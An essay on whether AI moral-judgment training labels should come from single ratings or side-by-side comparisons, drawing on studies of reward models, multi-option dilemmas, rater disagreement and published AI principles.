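| Both modes gave the same answer | 40.6% |
| One mode gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The modes gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two modes produced opposite winners in about one in seven comparisons, or about a third of the pairs where both modes produced a winner.

Some of the conflict between modes is ordinary disagreement between people. When another rater compared pairs of replies that three others had already judged, the new choice matched theirs only 63% of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half a match. The conflicts also involved replies that raters saw as close in quality, where chance matters most. Bansal and colleagues didn't measure how often people would contradict their own earlier answers in the same mode, so we don't know how much of the conflict the mode itself caused.

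It is also unclear which qualities each mode favours. According to the summary at the start of *Peering Through Preferences*, people give higher ratings to dense replies but prefer accurate ones when they compare. But in an example later in the paper, raters who compared two replies preferred the denser one, while those who rated them singly marked it down for its density.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on single ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 instead of people. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote 64 replies to each request, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human raters judged these replies against those of a stronger model. When they chose between two replies, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time with no reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they rated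 each reply alone, the two reward models raised the win rate by similar amounts, 5 points for the one trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

The kind of label therefore changed the system's replies enough for people to notice when they compared them. Single ratings may be too coarse to detect a real improvement. But a user who asks for advice and gets one reply is in the same position as the people who rated replies one at a time, and their ratings were about the same for the two reward models.

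## Which mode should set the target for training AI moral judgment?

Even if one mode measures people's moral views more accurately, a developer still has to decide whether an AI system should learn those views. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, grants that many people think it is fine to say you love a gift that you dislike. Anthropic still wants its models not to tell such white lies, partly because a model talks to so many people that a lie which seems right in one conversation can damage trust in later ones.

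Separate evaluation (SE) can accurately measure how people react to a single case, and joint evaluation (JE) how they rank it beside another. Neither is enough for a developer who wants people's considered views. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer deliberation. However, extra reflection didn't make philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases any less dependent on order, so the longer time people take over comparisons may not be a good reason to prefer JE. A better sign of a considered view is that a person gives it again a month later, when the case is paired with a different one. A developer could run this check on labels from either mode.

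Choosing a target is harder. A developer could match the labels to how people will use the system, favor labels from joint evaluation, collect labels from both modes, or train on principles instead of preferences.

### Matching the labels to the use

Hsee and Zhang's rule is to choose in the mode in which people will experience the result. A developer who applied this rule to labels would have raters judge an act alone when users will ask about a single act, such as whether it was wrong to read a sister's diary. When users will have to choose between options, such as two care homes for a parent, raters would compare the options.

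Raters who judge each reply on its own would notice what users will notice, and wouldn't reward differences that no user will see. Ratings and comparisons also complement each other, since ratings show whether a reply is good and comparisons can distinguish between replies with equal ratings.

But a question's wording is a poor guide to what the user has to decide. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses mentions one act, but she could also talk to him first, ask the finance department what the rules are, or do nothing. A rater who judges only the act she mentions may approve of it without noticing a better one. The colleague's interests also don't depend on how many options she considered. Hsee and Zhang meant their rule for choices that aim at a good experience, so it suits the tone of a reply better than the substance of moral advice.

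Matching would also build the reversal into the system. Landy and colleagues found opposite rankings of direct and indirect killing in the two modes. A system that learned both would give a user one ranking if she asked about the acts in separate conversations and the other if she asked about them together, and she would have no way to tell which to believe.

### Setting a policy for many people

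One argument for preferring comparisons is that a model advises many people. A juror who misjudges a case wrongs the people in that case, and another jury may err in the opposite direction. A model tends to give similar answers to similar questions, so its mistakes don't cancel out. In this respect it resembles an agency that sets a table of penalties, and it is fair to expect such an agency to check that its penalties make sense together.

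Anthropic describes an exercise that fits this argument. Suppose 1,000 users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so it is probably fine to tell them what not to combine. Because many people with different intentions send the same message, the model's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic also says the model should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. It should grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the answers can do little damage.

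A simple formula, which is not Anthropic's, shows how both can be right. Suppose a share p of senders would misuse a reply, each misuse does harm h, and each honest sender gains b. The reply does more good than harm when

(1 − p) × b > p × h

If one sender in a million would misuse the reply, it is worth giving unless a misuse does about a million times as much harm as an honest use does good. If 60% would misuse it, it is still worth giving if a misuse does less than two-thirds as much harm as an honest use does good. A rater who pictures a single sender doesn't take into account the share of senders who would misuse the reply.

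Thinking about policies also helps with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, since a rater who saw each piece alone might approve them all. Some risks appear only at scale. In the project behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), members of the public ranked replies to single messages. Before changing its models' rules, OpenAI also weighed risks the rankings couldn't reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation.

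The comparisons that developers usually collect don't provide this check, because each pairwise label covers only one message. One rater may prefer the reply that urges a user to report padded expenses, while another prefers the reply that advises a different user to keep quiet about a skipped safety inspection, and nobody sees the two pieces of advice side by side. To catch the incoherence, raters would have to compare advice across messages, as in Sunstein and colleagues' coherence test. Anthropic's exercise doesn't involve comparing cases either. The judge imagines other people who might have sent the same message, which a rater could also do in separate evaluation.

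Errors caused by comparison also do more harm when a model repeats them to many users. If comparing two replies makes raters overvalue long lists of considerations, a model trained on their ratings will give long lists to everybody.

### More than two options

Comparing more than two options brings raters closer to the global evaluation that Sunstein recommends. In OpenAI's project, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each rated 5 to 20 messages, ranking four replies to every message. OpenAI generated three of the four replies to represent different opinions about the best answer, so the contrast didn't depend only on what one system produced. Ranking four replies also gives six pairwise preferences, while an ordinary comparison of two replies gives one.

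Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens when a moral choice has more than two options. About half of their 307 dilemmas came from film plots and the rest from risky situations that an AI system might face. Each began with two options. The researchers added a compromise, which keeps part of what each side wants, and a "reframed" option, which changes the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the majority vote as the human choice.

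An added option won in 60% of the dilemmas where people wrote the additions and 62% of those where GPT-5 did. Two of the four options were additions, so random voting would already favour them half the time. The excess over chance came from compromises, which won 35% to 38% of the time against an expected 25%, while reframed options won about 25%.

The additions also changed which values people's choices reflected. In the dilemmas from film plots, choices moved towards wisdom (up 5.8 percentage points) and away from justice (down 3.7) and truthfulness (down 3.5). These shifts are small, and they depend on how a language model classified each option.

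A system trained on labels from two-option dilemmas would therefore learn to pick a side, while one trained on labels from four-option dilemmas would more often learn to look for a middle course. A middle course isn't always better. The added options did badly in the film dilemmas about safety and security, perhaps because people want a decisive answer when lives are at risk. Choi and colleagues also warn that instructions emphasising feasibility and conflict resolution may have favoured the added options.

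The 15 language models in the study chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written options were added to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, developers who use models as raters have reason to worry that those models favour model-written options.

### Keeping the disagreement

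If each mode reveals something that the other hides, a developer could collect both kinds of label and treat a disagreement between them as information. Imagine that one clinic carelessly loses the records of 40,000 patients, and that a clerk at another clinic sells the records of 12. A procedure for labelling these cases might go as follows:

1. A rater sees only the careless clinic and scores its conduct from 0 (not wrong) to 10 (extremely wrong). She gives it 4.
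2. She then sees the clerk's case as well, scores it 8 and says which conduct was worse.
3. She may keep her first score or change it. She raises it to 6.
4. She names what changed her mind, here the number of patients. The developer checks her explanation by showing other raters a version in which the careless clinic also lost 12 records. If they don't raise their scores, the number probably did cause the change.
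5. If raters agree after revising, the developer uses their answer as the label. If they remain divided, or can't decide, the developer keeps the case as an uncertain label.

The check in the fourth step matters because people often can't explain their own moral judgments, as with the doctrine of double effect.

Suppose six raters in ten still think the clerk behaved worse. If the developer recorded only the majority's answer, training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Recording a probability of 0.6 instead would put them only about 0.4 points apart under the usual reward formula.

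A probability can mislead too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferential gaps, in which a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't find them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A label of 0.5 implies that the options are tied, so that a slightly higher salary in the second country would be enough to make a person choose it, but for many people it wouldn't be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using representations that can leave options unranked, such as a range of scores for each option.

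The closest existing practice comes from the same OpenAI project. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants ranked four replies and then rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 messages and about 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. One message came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that doesn't scold.

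Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per message. For the manager's message, these include a warning about the legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype, but leave out the moral objection and the neutral tone. Training on this version would lose the disagreement about whether to moralise.

To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new replies. Participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about three pairs in four. The criteria therefore capture some of what people want. But participants had already ranked all four replies when they rated the criteria, so their ratings may reflect whatever stood out in the comparison. They also didn't judge any reply alone before comparing them, or revise their rankings.

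The full procedure would cost much more than ordinary labelling. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases, puts each in two pairs and wants five answers to every question. Comparing the 1,000 pairs takes 5,000 answers. Adding 5,000 single ratings, plus two revised scores and one reason for each comparison, brings the total to 25,000. Keeping the single ratings purely separate would require 5,000 different people. The developer would also have to choose which 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs to use. The developer could save money by testing a sample in both modes and running the full procedure only on the kinds of case where the modes disagree.

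Recording a disagreement also doesn't resolve it. If users ask about the two clinics, the system still has to reply, although it could explain that the answer depends on how much the number of patients should count. The procedure also favors joint evaluation, because the rater settles on her final score with both cases in view. The developer could ask her to judge the first case alone again a few weeks later to see whether the revision lasts.

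### Training on principles and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that a system's target should come from preferences. They call preference a thin concept because it shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why. In their model, people construct preferences when they evaluate each option by several standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, weigh the standards against one another as far as they can, and then decide.

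On this model, the modes can disagree for different reasons. With Hsee's dictionaries, comparison changes how students evaluate the number of entries. In the trolley cases, people understand the death tolls in either mode, so comparison probably changes the weighing instead. A preference label records only the decision, so a developer can't tell from it which stage caused the disagreement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social roles, such as general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. For example, a norm might require an assistant to ask whether the colleague had permission to claim the money before advising anyone to report him, even if raters prefer a more decisive reply.

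Developers already train their systems partly on written principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI states in it that it trains its models to follow these principles, but that its current models don't yet fully do so. Anthropic has replaced a list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains its reasons, because it thinks models that understand the reasons will handle new situations better.

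A stated reason can partly substitute for a comparison, as the range of exam scores did for the students who rated Jane. A system that has learned that every patient's loss of privacy counts can give weight to 40,000 patients without also seeing the case of the clerk who sold 12 records.

It is hard to check whether a system acts on such reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the verdicts of people and language models and the moral grounds they give, because a model can reach the same verdict as most people on different grounds. But it cautions against treating a model's explanation as direct evidence of its internal reasoning.

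### Who compares the cases?

People who write principles still have to compare cases to decide how far each principle extends and which one prevails in a conflict. Ranking priorities also requires comparing them, and Yuval Shany points out in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains such a ranking, along with many examples of decisions.

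The writers also choose the comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), most Model Spec examples pair a reply that follows a principle with one that breaks it, often for a hard message near an important boundary. In one example, a user wants help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply starts on the plan, while the other begins with ethical questions. The reply with ethical questions might seem responsible if read alone. The approved reply might look careless beside one with the same plan and a brief mention of the health risks.

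Asking the public for preferences doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that participants in its project judged behaviour in isolation, for instance by ranking replies about erotica without considering children's safety. They evaluated the replies jointly but didn't weigh one principle against another.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec rather than letting them set its principles directly. It had a model rank the same replies by applying the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That model had learned from human preferences during earlier training, which may have raised the figure. Where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible.

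The mode may matter less for drafting principles than for judging cases. To find changes worth making, OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns in these disagreements. One version read large batches of conversations, which made broad patterns easier to spot, and another read one conversation at a time, which allowed closer attention to subtle issues. The two versions proposed much the same changes. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI gives no figures for the overlap and both versions relied on the same automated rankings.

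Developers can also involve more people in writing the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained a model on principles drawn from public input. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and it did as well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. Those results don't show whether the model's moral judgments were more consistent.

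Outsiders can at least read principles and dispute them, which is hard to do with thousands of preference labels. OpenAI compares applying the Model Spec to the way case law clarifies a constitution's general rules through rulings on particular cases. Courts usually publish the cases as well as the rules. If developers published the cases their writers compared before settling on a principle, critics could compare them with other cases and see whether the principle still seemed right.
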